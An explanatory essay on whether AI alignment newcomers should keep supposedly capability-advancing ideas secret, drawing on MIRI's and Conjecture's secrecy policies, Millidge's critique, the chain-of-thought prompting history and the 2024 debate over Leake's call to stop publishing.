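# The argument that most newcomers' supposed AI infohazards are not hazardous

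## Why alignment researchers began keeping ideas secret, and what happened at MIRI

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers, or humanity at large, intend. Much of the discussion happens in public on LessWrong, a website open to anyone, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Some newcomers have read enough to believe that very capable AI could be catastrophic if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it. When they have an idea that they think would help somebody build such AI sooner, perhaps a training method or a theory of how minds learn, they are sometimes afraid to share it. They then tell nobody, even though they need someone more knowledgeable to judge whether the idea is any good.

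Other people on the same sites advise against this silence. They recommend presuming that a newcomer's supposedly dangerous idea is harmless unless there is evidence otherwise.

### Infohazards and exfohazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, according to LessWrong's reference page *Information Hazards*. He meant a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Most people now shorten it to "infohazard".

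"Infohazard" can mean information that harms the person who learns it, as a spoiler ruins a film, or information that harms the world because somebody can act on it. People mix up the two senses. Convergence Analysis' 2020 explainer *What are information hazards?* warned against using the word only for the first kind. Some forum writers now call the second kind "exfohazards". Nearly all the worries about AI concern the second kind, though most people who voice them still write "infohazard".

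Bostrom also classified hazards by what spreads, and two of his categories matter here. An idea hazard is a general idea that can cause harm even without the details. For example, a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may not need a blueprint. An attention hazard comes from pointing out information that is already public, which can help someone who wants to do damage and would otherwise have many possibilities to search through. Convergence Analysis added a weaker category, the "potential information hazard", for information that might cause harm, though nobody has a specific reason to expect it to. Many newcomers' fears seem to belong there.

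### The case for caution, and the reply to it

The simplest argument for keeping an idea secret is that publication can't be undone, while someone who waits can still publish later. A second argument is that far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe, so a finding useful to both groups will mostly serve the larger one. The aim is therefore differential progress, which means advancing safety relative to capabilities, because a discovery can add to what people know about safety and still leave it further behind if it advances capabilities more.

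One participant in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue about a year of alignment research, drew the tradeoff as a graph, with AI capability on the horizontal axis and alignment progress on the vertical. Each research programme is an arrow. Some arrows are long and add a lot of capability along with alignment progress, while others are tiny but have fewer such side effects. A long arrow reaches the required level of alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) if alignment is fairly easy, but reaches AGI first if alignment is hard. Two people who agree on what an idea would do can therefore disagree about publishing it because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

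The unilateralist's curse arises when many people can each release something, because the one who most underrates the harm decides for all of them. Suppose twenty people independently hit on the same harmful idea, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The usual remedy is for each person to be more reluctant to publish than their own judgement suggests. But if one of the twenty resolves never to publish, the chance falls only to 62 percent. Restraint works when nearly everyone with the idea practises it, and a newcomer has no way of knowing who the others are.

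People who argue for sharing ideas instead make three separate claims. The first is that the supposedly hazardous idea is already known. The second is that it does not work, or that nobody who builds AI would adopt it. The third is that secrecy does harm, because the field loses discussion and the author loses the feedback that would have exposed a mistake.

Any of these can be true without the others. A new idea may be useless, and repeating a well-known but powerful one could still do harm if attention hazards are real. Keeping a truly dangerous idea secret also has drawbacks, but they are worth accepting. So even if most newcomers' ideas are old, they could still be harmful.

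### MIRI's policy of November 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is the best-documented case of an alignment organisation choosing secrecy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI (2024), they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment instead. Others have since shown similar caution. The company Conjecture adopted an infohazard policy in 2022, and in 2024 the researcher Tamsin Leake called on people to stop publishing AI ideas.

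In 2017 MIRI began a research programme to find new foundations for AI, as an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-adjustment procedure behind modern machine learning. MIRI's *2018 Update*, published in November 2018 under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

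MIRI's staff were cautious about releasing research even before the policy existed. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled in the same post that staff had "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction was not dangerous before they released it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. By her account, it involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

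Soares argued that sharing MIRI's insights could be dangerous because it is hard to foresee where a basic insight will lead. MIRI was pursuing what it called deconfusion, which means getting to the point where one can think about a subject such as optimization without talking nonsense. Soares thought the results might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. It keeps errors in check but will never make a computer multiply faster, and MIRI should spread insights like that as widely as it can. But the results might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. An alignment insight of that sort might lead years later to a capabilities insight (an idea that makes AI more powerful or cheaper to build),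 and researchers could not tell beforehand which sort they had.

MIRI conceded that this worry shrinks if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in general, is near. If existing methods are almost there already, abstract theory has no time to influence them. But the staff disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares would not commit to a policy that was safe only if it was near.

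He also had reasons that did not depend on anyone misusing the ideas. Researchers, himself included, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences for capabilities they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at "closed" retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The policy let them develop an idea first and worry about releasing it later. These reports are weak evidence because they come from people who already favoured the arrangement, but they do describe something the researchers had tried.

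Soares also doubted that outsiders were missing much. Working engineers had no use for logical induction, and he compared MIRI's unfinished research to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. This comes close to the claim behind the counter-norm, that nobody would take the idea up. MIRI drew the opposite conclusion, that little is lost by withholding work hardly anyone would use.

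The post also listed drawbacks of secrecy. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers and to raise money. It would get less feedback from people elsewhere and give them less help, and secrecy would add social and administrative burdens. MIRI expected these drawbacks "to be substantial" but still forecast "a significant net speed-up to our research progress".

Little of this applies to a newcomer working alone. MIRI mainly hoped that secrecy would let colleagues talk freely among themselves before anyone had to decide what was dangerous. Someone without colleagues doesn't get that benefit by keeping ideas secret.

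### What became of the research

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory, and he did not name secrecy as a cause. Part of the trouble was that the work was moving too slowly for a field that, in his view, had a deadline.

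This is some evidence against the forecast of a speed-up, but it doesn't refute it, since the work might have gone even more slowly in the open. A critic could point out that outside feedback helps expose flawed theories early, and that MIRI had knowingly given some of it up. The 2020 account doesn't show which reading is right. MIRI also kept most of its other research undisclosed, and cautioned that what it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole.

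In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, repeated the verdict of 2020 and put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" the new top priority. Neither announcement included a judgement on the nondisclosure policy, but one of Bourgon's reasons bears on it. MIRI reported that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its staff think it more plausible that humanity could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. By Soares's 2018 reasoning, that weakens the case for hiding abstract theory. One could argue that if only one or two ideas are missing, anyone who has one should be more careful than ever, but this would matter for MIRI only if the missing ideas were of the kind it worked on.

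### What the researchers said about secrecy

Thomas Kwa's judgement that MIRI was "overly cautious with infosec" (information security) is often quoted, including in *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 essay by the LessWrong user 307th against this kind of withdrawal. Kwa was at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, after the 2017 programme had wound down, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored.

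According to Kwa, the fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was good for both alignment and capabilities, and that if the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking would spread through the field and then to OpenAI. Kwa said in the dialogue that the team lacked the evidence to believe this and "should have shared more". Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. Kwa thought full access to them would have made the project more likely to succeed, but he was not sure.

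The rules were hard to apply. As Kwa understood them, team members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project but could share their own as they saw fit. But the project was meant to teach them Soares's way of thinking, so it was hard to tell whose idea was whose. Sharing anything required a long conversation about where each idea came from, which discouraged sharing altogether. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher outside the project, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. In this case, the claims that the supposedly dangerous ideas are already known and that secrecy does harm both look right.

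Kwa suggested instead working in public until impressive results began to appear, and then going private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. Soares's 2018 argument conflicts with this plan, because an insight that looks unimpressive today may be the one that matters in ten years.

In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a reader called the fear "an extraordinary thing to believe" and asked what evidence supported it. Kwa answered with estimates, all of which he called very rough. He gave a 15 percent chance that the way of thinking was useful at all. If it was, he gave a 15 percent chance that it would spread if the team was careful, and 50 percent if the team talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without, so caution reduced the danger by about five percentage points.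 Earlier in the project he would have put usefulness at 45 percent, which makes the reduction nearly sixteen points. Given such odds, a reasonable person could go along with the rules, because a team with a small chance of success can do more harm than good on average if sharing carries even a modest risk.

Soares replied that people had overstated his beliefs. He thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, but he was not confident that any of them would. "Most ideas don't work!" he wrote. He added that, under his agreement with the team, its members owed their discretion to one of their own, Vivek Hebbar, and to Hebbar's judgement, and that he had perhaps failed to make this clear. If so, some of the paralysis came from researchers following a stricter rule than their mentor had intended. Another commenter in the thread defended the arrangement as voluntary, since anyone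 who found the secrecy unjustified could decline to work with Soares, but had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing for some people".

Kwa's teammates did not all share his view. Jeremy Gillen found the security requirements "basically reasonable" and described the experience as strongly positive, though he agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Kwa blamed the lack of progress mostly on the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication between them, though secrecy was also among his complaints.

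Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described an earlier period in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). As people around her came to expect AGI sooner, she wrote, many colleagues moved to secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Management told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to ask an executive, who could connect people with similar interests. Taylor also reported that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because they thought a real conversation about the question would make it arrive sooner. If her recollection is right, people had come to treat even a forecast of dates as dangerous information, though it is far from a training method.

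Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, so her account is not direct evidence of how that policy worked. The 2018 post may even have been a partial remedy, since under it researchers judged whether an idea was dangerous before telling outsiders, rather than before talking to colleagues. Years later, Kwa's team still worked without most of its mentor's models. Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood on a few specific claims. His example from her essay concerned a plan for using advanced AI, and he did not dispute her account of the secrecy rules point by point.

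Secrecy also affects people who never worked at MIRI. In *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* (2024), one alignment researcher tries to find out why people in the field disagree so widely about how hard alignment is. The researcher thought part of the answer was that they have different detailed pictures of how an AGI would work, and some of those systems would be much easier to align than others. They seldom compare these pictures, for fear of contributing to capabilities, and this "massively hampers the alignment discussion".

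Outsiders have not seen MIRI's unpublished work, so this testimony does not settle whether MIRI had anything worth hiding. One commenter replying to 307th's essay wrote "I don't know the secrets" and declined to say who was right. He added that the hidden material might not even be alignment research, only ideas with some bearing on it. The programme's failure does not show that the ideas were harmless, since a theory can fail to make AI safe and still contain something that makes AI more capable. MIRI's defenders also cannot point to a disaster that secrecy prevented. Shlegeris's opinion is the nearest thing to an independent check, but it covers one team's work in one year and is public only through Kwa's retelling.

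## Conjecture's secrecy policy and the critique by Beren Millidge

Kwa's team at MIRI worked under secrecy rules that its members and their mentor understood differently. Conjecture, a London start-up that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in late 2021 to do alignment research, published its secrecy rules in July 2022. A year later Beren Millidge, a researcher who had worked there, argued that such norms usually do more harm than good.

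### How the policy worked

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and they had to treat everything connected with it as secret unless they had agreed in writing to an exemption. Staff could share private projects with whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organisation, but nobody could write about them on LessWrong or in a paper. Staff could discuss public projects with anyone.

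Each secret or private project had an access document, which recorded who knew about it and what they could tell others. Leahy, the infohazard coordinator, had access to every project. He led the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

Staff were to make a new project secret by default if it could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress". Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. A secret project could become private only if all its members and Leahy agreed. To make it public, the members also needed the agreement of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering several candidates for this role, including Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job.

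Leahy told an interviewer that such a policy was like a seat belt. He expected to release most of Conjecture's work, but he wanted to keep results inside the company until it knew whether they were safe, because somebody adjusting a neural network to make it easier to interpret might accidentally make it five times more efficient.

The company also kept secrets from most of its own employees, because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of n people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, the chance that nothing leaks is pⁿ. Conjecture calculated that for 30 people, this chance is 74 percent if each person is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, and 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. For five people, the same reliabilities give 95, 77 and 59 percent.

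Conjecture chose these percentages for illustration. The calculation also treats every leak the same, whether the listener works at a rival laboratory or is a friend who soon forgets the secret. Conjecture answered that anyone who hears a secret could pass it to someone able to use it.

The policy's examples of presumptive infohazards included code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. They also included letting outsiders learn that Conjecture was using, or was merely interested in using, a technique already in the published literature. This rule applies Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard, so the fact that a technique is already public does not justify revealing Conjecture's use of it or interest in it.

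Conjecture saw value in sharing ideas. Its staff wrote that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food," and that the whole value of such ideas lies in passing them on. But its rules could let an employee learn from a conversation while giving very little back. In one of Conjecture's worked examples, an employee is at an informal gathering of alignment researchers when somebody brings up an exciting idea close to the employee's secret project. The employee may not discuss the project or related ideas, even if the two might never meet again, but may find out how far the other person has got.

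One early reader of the policy worried that a coordinator with great power over a project but no daily contact with it tends to slow everything down. In this reader's hypothetical example, a project finished two months later than it could have because the coordinator was always busy, so the team put off talking to three colleagues who each greatly sped up the work once they heard about it. Another early reader noted that because every member had to agree, the restrictions on a secret became harder to relax as more people learned it.

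Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that their researchers could talk to each other more freely. By its own account, many were supportive, but none publicly committed to anything similar. Without such commitments, the policy did little about the unilateralist's curse.

### Why secret ideas look better than they are

Millidge came to alignment believing that people should keep potentially dangerous ideas to themselves. By August 2023, when he published his essay, he thought they should do so only in exceptional cases. His main argument is about how keeping an idea secret affects its author's judgement.

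An author who keeps an idea secret gets no feedback on it, so nobody can say that it has already been tried or point out a flaw that an outsider would see at once. An experiment would help, but experiments are slow and fiddly, and people in alignment often look down on such experiments as capabilities work. The author also seldom searches the literature, which may be rational, since a thorough search is tedious and has little point for an idea they have decided not to pursue. But without these checks the idea still looks new, so the author concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to come by and becomes quicker to judge the next one dangerous.

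Millidge wrote that people had told him many times that they had "super infohazardous" ideas. When he later learned what the ideas were, he found that they had been in the machine-learning literature for several years. The evidence that they worked was very mixed, so few people knew about them, and the supposed discoverer had not come across them.

Even a careful search would miss many failures, because researchers can rarely publish a paper reporting only that an idea did not work. An apparent gap in the literature may therefore be one of the "dead-zones of failed PhD projects". If a simple idea seems untried, several students have quite likely tried and abandoned it.

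This is the most direct testimony for the counter-norm, but it is one person's recollection, and he gave no examples or count. He could also judge only the ideas that people eventually told him, and people are probably more willing to reveal an idea once they no longer believe it is dangerous. His explanation of why such mistakes should be common doesn't depend on that sample, though, and it applies most strongly to people working alone.

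Status makes the problem worse, because a person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both clever and responsible, and nobody can show otherwise without seeing the idea. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an asset, so its price stays too high. He expected both sincere and cynical claims to multiply, since people gain by claiming a hazard and lose nothing by being wrong. He added that inside organisations, access to secret work becomes a mark of rank, and leaders can deflect questions about a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share.

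Conjecture had foreseen part of Millidge's critique. Its staff wrote that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status", and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Millidge did not name the organisations he had in mind, so his essay doesn't show whether Conjecture kept secrets from conferring status.

Millidge saw two problems with the compromise of letting a small group of trusted people see everything and give feedback. He thought the group would soon have more requests than it could handle, and that most of the insights alignment needs would come from people outside any group one could pick today. If machine-learning researchers had shared their results only with those who were already experts in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out.

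He proposed that people should call something infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence on four points:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community does not already know about it.
4. It is purely a capabilities idea, with no implications for safety.

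Millidge did not deny that real infohazards exist. He wrote that someone who stumbles on a completely new technique that speeds up training a hundredfold should generally not share it. But a newcomer with an untested idea can't tell whether it is such a technique. Showing that something works at scale takes money, computers and usually colleagues, so a newcomer who requires this proof before calling an idea hazardous could hardly ever do so, even in the rare case where the idea is hazardous.

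### Chain-of-thought prompting

In the comments on a LessWrong link to the essay, a sympathetic reader who couldn't picture the ideas Millidge meant asked for examples that were by now widely known or obviously harmless. Another commenter offered chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This commenter, who admitted to not being "on the inside", had gathered that people at Conjecture came up with the technique and decided it was infohazardous, shortly before others published it.

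That is hearsay, and it probably names the wrong organisation. In the interview where he compared secrecy to a seat belt, Leahy said EleutherAI, the volunteer research group he helped found before Conjecture, had made the discovery. He said EleutherAI found at least two capabilities advances "ahead of anyone else in the world" and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which the group later published.

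According to Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, however, early users of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 discovered the technique in July 2020, and EleutherAI rediscovered it afterwards. These users included players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model failed at most simple multiplication when a user asked only for the answer, but it could succeed if a player set up a scene in which a fictional character worked through the problem in dialogue.

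The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* on Gwern's website links to examples that anonymous users posted on the message board 4chan in 2020, and to a post dated 17 July of that year. A LessWrong post called *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* contained another early example. The directory also lists later work by professional researchers, including a 2021 paper by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads" for intermediate steps, and the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues at Google that introduced the name "chain-of-thought prompting". Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* dates the Google paper to January 2022, so the gap was about eighteen months rather than the two years in the title.

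The idea was already public when EleutherAI withheld it, but it was still useful. The forum post *Impact of let's think step by step is all you need* quotes the results of a 2022 paper by Kojima and colleagues, who added "let's think step by step" to their questions without changing the model. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent.

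Gwern explains the gain by multiplying probabilities, as Conjecture did for leaks. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 90 percent of the time solves the whole problem about 60 percent of the time, but raising its accuracy to 99 percent per step raises that to about 95 percent. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, and getting the same improvement from size alone might require a model more than ten times as large. Gwern adds that by 2023 developers were routinely training models on written-out reasoning, with large gains in capability.

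In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak sees a warning for anyone who hopes to measure what a model can do before releasing it, since researchers found out about a year and a half late that GPT-3 was much more capable than they had thought. The episode is also relevant to secrecy, because it shows that an obscure idea can work. The ideas Millidge heard about were obscure because they had not worked very well, and that is usually the right guess about an obscure idea. But chain-of-thought reasoning did work, and was obscure because the people who had noticed it were mostly playing games.

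His four-part test does not clearly settle this case. The technique greatly improved a real system at scale. Whether the machine-learning community already knew about it depends on whether GPT-3 hobbyists count as members. It was not purely a capabilities idea, because safety researchers later began to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, and the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists several papers on how well this works. Someone applying the test in 2021 could have published or kept quiet, depending on whether they foresaw that use.

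EleutherAI's silence probably achieved little. One forum post argued that the gap between the players' discovery and general awareness had "drastically slowed down progress", because laboratories began training models to reason in steps only once the idea was well known. A critic replied that the delay had almost no effect on timelines, since people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, it was an obvious thing to try when a model has to do mathematics, and it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. The other side answered that publicity had also made models more impressive to customers and investors, and that earlier investment compounds. Neither side produced records from inside the laboratories. Even if the delay did matter, it happened mostly because professionals weren't paying attention to gamers, and EleutherAI only avoided drawing their attention sooner.

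### Who is speaking, and who listens

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with an interest in neuroscience, thought Millidge's test might have been an improvement in the places where Millidge had worked, but objected to it as a general rule. He was troubled by the requirement that an idea work at scale, because he expects transformative AI to need a new paradigm. He imagined a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. The first rockets would be far behind the best aeroplanes, and for a long time they would not fly at all, because somebody would still have to invent rocket fuel. Inventing the fuel would be progress, but no test on aeroplanes would detect it. Byrnes thought obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models do nothing impressive might be doing the most hazardous AI work in the world, because a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for very powerful AI.

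This looks like an argument for more secrecy, but another of Byrnes's points suggests that newcomers have less reason to worry. He wanted to ask exactly what a person is deciding to say, to whom and in what context. Whatever the next paradigm is, he wrote, someone has already proposed it and it has not caught on. A random person naming it correctly is probably not an infohazard, because random people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. It might be different for a leading researcher giving a keynote at NeurIPS, someone who controls funding, or someone who publishes code that others can run immediately.

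Chain-of-thought prompting is a good example of this, since anonymous players described it in 2020 and it became famous after Google's researchers wrote it up. But if nobody listens to newcomers, they may not get the feedback that is supposed to reward them for speaking up. Useful feedback is still somewhat more likely than real harm, because it takes only one knowledgeable reader, while harm requires someone with the means to build what the newcomer describes and the conviction to try.

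Byrnes did not dispute what Millidge had seen, but noted that Millidge had worked closer to mainstream capabilities research than he had. As Byrnes understood it, Millidge's company wanted to be ahead of everyone in some aspects of capabilities. Thousands of other engineers are also likely to have the kind of ideas that come from such a place. Byrnes would also ask whether capabilities researchers will find and publish an idea anyway.

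### Do a few ideas drive a field?

Millidge blamed secrecy norms partly on a "great man" theory of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem and everyone else hardly matters. He expected alignment to need many people building on one another's work, as other sciences do. Much of the LessWrong discussion was about this.

One commenter replied that the outliers are ideas, regardless of who has them. Quantum mechanics and the discovery that gradient descent can train very deep networks can each be stated briefly, and much later work consists of applying them. If such an idea leaked, the commenter argued, a large industry could do the rest through routine labour. An opponent thought this undervalued the labour, because deep learning had succeeded mostly through more computing power and data, with theory lagging behind, and steelmakers had also succeeded long before a theory explained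 why.

Another commenter pointed out that secrecy doesn't really require a belief in lone geniuses, because dangerous information is safer with a small group precisely if small groups can't build much by themselves. A further suggestion was to compare delays. This commenter estimated that there are 10 to 100 times as many capabilities researchers as alignment researchers, and asked whether withholding an idea would delay capabilities by more months than the secrecy procedures would delay alignment. The comparison is sensible, though both delays are guesses when the idea is untested.

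The longest argument was about Claude Shannon, who developed information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. A defender of the lone-discoverer view offered him as the clearest example. Engineers had assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of channel. Shannon showed that every channel has a single capacity and every signal a single entropy, both measured in bits, and that a signal can be sent almost without error if its entropy is below the channel's capacity.

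A sceptic answered that Hartley had published *Transmission of Information* in 1928, when Shannon was 12, and that Shannon was only among the first to meet the practical problem. A telegraph clerk can repair one wrong letter in a plain message, but one wrong letter in an encrypted message can make all of it unreadable. Once enough people were sending encrypted messages over noisy lines, the sceptic argued, someone else would soon have solved the problem.

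The defender pointed to error-correcting codes, which add bits to a message so the receiver can correct errors. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, invented the first efficient one in 1950, and nobody had come close before. Another sceptic thought the gain was small, since Hamming's code uses seven bits to send four bits of data, while sending the data twice with a check bit each time takes ten. Such codes were also hardly practical before digital computers.

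They did not settle it, but the defender agreed that Shannon would seem less important if anyone had reached efficient codes without knowing his theory. The transistor, also from Bell Labs, fails that kind of test, because other laboratories were close enough that its inventors worried about losing the patent. Chain-of-thought prompting also fails, because game players, EleutherAI's volunteers and at least two teams of professional researchers all arrived at it within about eighteen months, and none of them could have kept it secret by staying silent.

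## The 2024 call to stop publishing AI ideas, and the replies

Millidge wanted people to call an idea dangerous only when they had strong evidence that it was. Tamsin Leake put the burden of proof on those who considered an idea safe. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the mathematical theory of agents and their goals. In her LessWrong post *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), she argued that almost any idea about AI could be an exfohazard, and that alignment researchers should share such ideas only privately with colleagues they trust.

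### Leake's argument

Leake judged an idea by differential progress, meaning whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. She thought ideas almost never do, because capabilities researchers are more numerous and better funded, and because a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is harder to build if it has to be aligned. She also thought that no alignment plan fails harmlessly, since implementing one carelessly produces a powerful AI that isn't aligned.

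She also suspected that capabilities researchers gain more from each published idea than alignment researchers do. If people who worry about alignment tend to reason better, they have probably already worked out more of what they need.

Leake argued that even if a newcomer's idea will hardly matter, the direction of its effect is more important than the size, because the overall risk depends on many small effects. She also argued that whether an idea is already public is a matter of degree, because hardly anyone already focuses on the ideas that would help them most. If a ship has 85 percent sailed, she wrote, it is better not to bring that up to 87 percent. This argument applies Bostrom's concept of attention hazard to nearly everything people write about AI. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help either, because readers learn from the label that the idea is powerful.

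Leake admitted that researchers had no good system for sharing ideas privately. She advised people to keep their ideas to themselves or, if they found that too hard, to stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as playing the video game Factorio. She conceded that alignment would be harder if nobody published, but thought silence was better than the habit of casually posting research that capabilities researchers could use.

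She is right that a tiny harm with no benefit is still a harm. But someone with an untested idea usually can't tell whether it would help alignment or capabilities more. One commenter also pointed out that people who accept no capabilities progress at all can never discuss AI in a group, so they have to name an amount they would accept.

In the comments, Leake described a more modest aim, which was to get people to weigh whether to publish. She thought many posted by default and overestimated the benefit, and she agreed that they should do whatever has the best expected consequences. Most of her critics could accept that. Elsewhere on LessWrong, she wrote that she was uncertain whether spreading insights about AI did more harm than good, but leaned towards thinking it did.

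She also thought some work was generally good to publish, such as decision theory and other research on what goal to give an AI, as opposed to how to make the AI pursue it. But one commenter thought that even using the word "agency" in discussions of AI advances capabilities. If readers who care about this can't agree on whether decision theory is safe to publish, a newcomer is unlikely to be able to sort safe ideas from dangerous ones by subject.

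### The replies by Gao and Chan

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, sympathised with being careful but thought Leake's advice would substantially hurt alignment. He did think that alignment people working directly on capabilities should stop.

Gao's first point was that ideas that help capabilities a lot are very hard to find. Most AI papers make no real progress, so they are a poor guide to how much insight an important advance requires. He also thought that people who do find such an idea will struggle to convince anyone unless they have a reputation for being right. Everyone in the field is promoting their own plan for reaching AGI, and researchers hear so many ideas that they ignore any without strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. Gao argued that the scarce resource is knowledge of which ideas are correct.

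All this is more reassuring for a newcomer, who has neither experiments nor a reputation, than for an established researcher, whose endorsement other people use to decide which ideas deserve their time. Gao did not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his argument, and Byrnes had made a similar distinction between a random person and a keynote speaker.

Gao also worried about fear's effect on the field. He thought alignment researchers benefit from understanding in depth how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI. In his view, discussion suffers when people are too scared to talk about this, and it is even worse when they become too scared to think about it.

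Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, agreed with Gao and explained why newcomers overrate their ideas. Newcomers are far from the frontier of AI research, and much of that research is secret. Someone who doesn't work at a leading laboratory or follow the latest papers will naturally think an idea is newer than it is, and someone too scared to investigate it may never find out, as Millidge had also argued. Newcomers also seldom learn about the clever ideas that failed. Chan's examples included much of the work on Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters. Some successful techniques, such as the widely used training algorithm Adam, arguably worked for reasons other than those their inventors gave. People who don't know this history tend to overestimate how much of the field's progress came from insight.

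According to Chan, it is hard to advance capabilities much by accident, because most capabilities work consists of experiments and few capabilities researchers will listen to anyone who hasn't done any. Someone who has thought of a cheap way to make training more efficient, and has confirmed in small or medium-sized experiments that it works, should reconsider publishing it. But that person has deliberately done capabilities research and ought to know it.

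Chan also rejected Leake's suggestion that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less. A capabilities researcher can change a model and measure whether its predictions improve. Nobody has an equally simple test for a theory of how an AI might deceive its overseers, so alignment researchers can more easily go wrong and depend more on criticism from colleagues.

He thought that very few capabilities insights, and possibly none, had come out of alignment work. He suggested that if Leake knew of many that were too dangerous to name, a trusted third party could check them. One of her supporters had already declined to give examples, since naming them would defeat the purpose. This secrecy makes the lack of public examples weaker evidence that few such insights exist than it would be in another field, but it also leaves anyone who doubts the danger with nothing to examine.

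Chan would agree that people should stop publishing existing alignment work if he believed it did nothing for alignment, and he might then want them to stop doing it altogether. He expected his largest disagreement with Leake to be over whether that work helped.

### Whether people can think well in secret

Another commenter, who had been studying the basics of deep learning and posting about them, called Leake's proposal "undignified". The commenter argued that nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". The commenter added that writing the posts had slightly improved both the writer's and the readers' understanding, and that people who understand a technology better should make better decisions about it.

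The commenter also asked where Leake would draw the line, and whether Alan Turing or Charles Babbage should have kept quiet. Music generators attract money to AI, the commenter said, but are not designed to become superintelligent, and some researchers only want better models of how primates see. A supporter of Leake replied that the posts were themselves a good example of work whose harms outweighed its benefits, and advised the author to discuss it only in private messages.

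MIRI's staff had reported the opposite experience in 2018, but they had colleagues to talk to.

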